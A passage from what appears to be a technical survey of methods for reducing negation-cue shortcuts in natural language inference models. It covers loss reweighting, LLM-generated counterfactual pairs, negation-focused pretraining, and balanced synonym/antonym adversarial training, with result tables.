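The loss is computed from the two models' combined prediction, but only the main model is used after training. Suppose a hypothesis-only model, given "Nobody is outside", assigns a probability of 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other labels, while the main model assigns one third to each label. The combined probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label is contradiction, the gradient on the main model's score for that label has a size of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 0.67 if the main model were training alone. If the correct label is entailment, the size is 0.95. The main model therefore learns much more from a pair when the cue predicts the wrong label than when it predicts the right one.

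*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses the name for a simpler scheme, which multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

*w* = 1 / ( *c*^λ + *ε* )

Here *c* is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, *λ* is 1.5 and *ε* is a small constant. The weights are then divided by their average. According to the paper, a pair that requires the premise (*c* = 0.38) gets a weight of 2.74, and a "nobody" pair (*c* = 0.91) gets 0.27. These weights differ tenfold, but the formula gives less than a fourfold difference.

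A bigger problem is that *c* measures the hypothesis-only model's confidence, not its correctness. A true sentence containing "nobody" would get the same low weight as a false one, because that model would be just as confident about it. The rare pairs with true sentences could teach a model to check the premise, but this scheme reduces their weight, while the standard one increases it.

The results are modest. Accuracy on SNLI went from 89.30% to 89.10%, and the share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's went from 49.85% to 45.00%. That share can't fall to zero in a good model, since even a perfect one would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. (The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower figure is compatible with 45.00% agreement on the same pairs.)

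On 150 SNLI pairs with a negation word and many shared words, the reweighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%. The difference is about six answers, and the paper concludes that the two models make comparable mistakes on negation.

Methods of this kind don't remove the cue from the model. Mendelson and Belinkov trained simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors to detect biased features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. The classifiers detected that feature more easily in the more robust models than in ordinary ones. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same for negation words on FEVER with every method it tested except its own, which was designed to make such features harder to extract.

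That doesn't necessarily mean the repair failed. Joshi and colleagues found a similar result for negation on MultiNLI, and they expect it for any word the model still needs.

### The same hypothesis with a new premise

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in pairs labeled contradiction, so reweighting SNLI cannot teach a model when a sentence with that phrase is true. That requires new examples, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* supplies.

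The method takes pairs containing phrases closely tied to a label and has GPT-5 mini change a few words of the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the label changes. In an invented example, the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" contradicts "A man is standing on the pavement" but follows from "A bicycle is standing on an empty pavement". Two language models must both accept each new pair. In the resulting validation set, "nobody is" appears equally often with entailment and contradiction.

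The training set had 14,631 original pairs and an edited counterpart for each. One version of ELECTRA-small trained further on only this set, and the other also trained on 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs, resampled each epoch. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pairs and on the new set, along with consistency, the share of originals for which the model labeled both the original and its edited counterpart correctly.

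| Training | Ordinary SNLI | New set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then the new pairs alone | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the new pairs mixed with SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in the ordinary pairs avoided most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain. Consistency is a much better measure than accuracy here, because a model that ignores the premise must give the same answer to both pairs. Since their labels differ, its consistency score is zero.

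This repair fits the third view best of those tried so far. Ignoring "nobody" wouldn't help the model, because the word still matters, but it isn't enough on its own. The sentences are grammatical, so the labels don't depend on how a reader corrects an ungrammatical one.

The new set mixes negation with other cues, such as "is sleeping" and "at home", and the published scores don't separate them, so the gain on negation alone could be larger or smaller than 17.5 points. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. The models that checked the labels had to treat each premise as a complete description of the scene, so anyone not mentioned is absent. Under that rule, a caption about a dog in a field entails "Nobody is in the field", which a more cautious reader would call neutral.

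### Practice with negation before fine-tuning

Rezaei and Blanco suspect that models like BERT handle negation badly because it seldom matters in their initial training. They therefore add another training stage before fine-tuning, using Wikipedia text that needs no human labels.

Rezaei and Blanco designed two tasks. In the first, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the second, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second really follows the first. The wrong answers are the true next sentences with a negation added or removed. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the real continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images." Both continuations are about the same thing, so the model can't choose by topic. They used rules for "not", "n't" and "never" to produce the reversed sentences,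 and 96 of the 100 they checked were correct.

The clearest gains were on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Each passage also has three edited versions, which paraphrase the negated sentence, change what the negation applies to, or remove the negation. The paraphrase should not change the answer, but the other two edits can. The strictest score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original and all three edits, so a model can't score well by ignoring negation or overreacting to it. With the second task, RoBERTa-base rose from 2.4% to 17.6% on this score and RoBERTa-large from 29.6% to 34.0%.

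The effect on NLI was smaller. The negated pairs are the ones Hossain's group made by adding "not" to the premise, the hypothesis or both.

| Model | SNLI | SNLI, negated | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, negated | RTE, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.9% | 44.8% | 84.5% | 63.5% | 52.7% |
| BERT-base with the second task | 90.8% | 47.4% | 84.5% | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 56.0% | 90.6% | 69.9% | 84.7% |
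| RoBERTa-large with the second task | 93.0% | 56.5% | 90.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% |

BERT gained a lot on RTE, but neither model improved much on SNLI or MultiNLI. On the negated SNLI pairs, always answering "neutral" would score about 56.5%, the same as RoBERTa-large after the extra training. A plausible reason is that, after the extra training on negation, the models are fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of SNLI pairs in which negation is rare and often makes no difference to the label. If so, that would be a reason to combine this approach with counterfactual pairs, which are used during fine-tuning.

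### Ignoring harmless edits and noticing meaningful ones

Verma and Agarwal's training may replace one error with its opposite, a problem that is well studied in image recognition. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares the usual adversarial examples with a second kind, in which a small change alters the correct label but the model's answer stays the same.

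Defences against the usual kind of adversarial example typically train the model to keep its answer for every change below some size. This has the same problem as the similarity filters for attacks, since adding "not" is a smaller change than many paraphrases. A limit small enough to exclude "not" lets those paraphrases fool the model, while one large enough to cover them makes the model overlook "not". A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches the correct labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

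They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. One model had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, no change within a set limit could move it from the original label. They altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, mostly in ways that made people see a different digit, and the model agreed with people on only 12% of them. The guarantee held, but it kept the model on the original label even when the digit had changed. A guarantee that "nobody" never changes a model's answer would cause the same error when the word changes a sentence's meaning.

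Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. Their synonym attack tries to change a model's answer with words that should keep the label. Their antonym attack swaps one word for an opposite, and succeeds if the model keeps an answer that should have changed. They compared ordinary training on MultiNLI with a defence that randomly swaps in synonyms during training, and with their own method, which uses both kinds of edit. It adds a penalty:

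max( 0, *d*(*x*, *x*_s) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*_a) )

Here *d* is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two inputs, *x*_s is the input with synonyms, *x*_a is the input with an antonym, and *m* is a margin. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is at least *m* farther from the original than the synonym version.

| Model | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
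|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | synonyms only | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | both | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | synonyms only | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | both | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training on synonyms alone made the models worse at detecting antonyms, a decline that was barely visible in ordinary accuracy. Training on both synonyms and antonyms reduced both weaknesses, though it protected less well against synonyms than training on synonyms alone. The antonym figures are somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues assume that each swap changes the label, though they acknowledge that some don't. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather doesn't affect the label if the hypothesis concerns only the plan to go out.

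Chen and colleagues also tried adding or removing a negation on the verb. As the models became more resistant to synonyms, they got worse at detecting these edits when classifying pairs of questions as duplicates, but not significantly worse on MultiNLI. Resistance to synonyms therefore doesn't always make a model less sensitive to "not". But these models had not been trained to keep their answers when a negation word appeared, as Verma and Agarwal's were with "nobody". A balanced version of that training would match each stray "nobody" with grammatical sentences in which the word decides the label, some true and some false.
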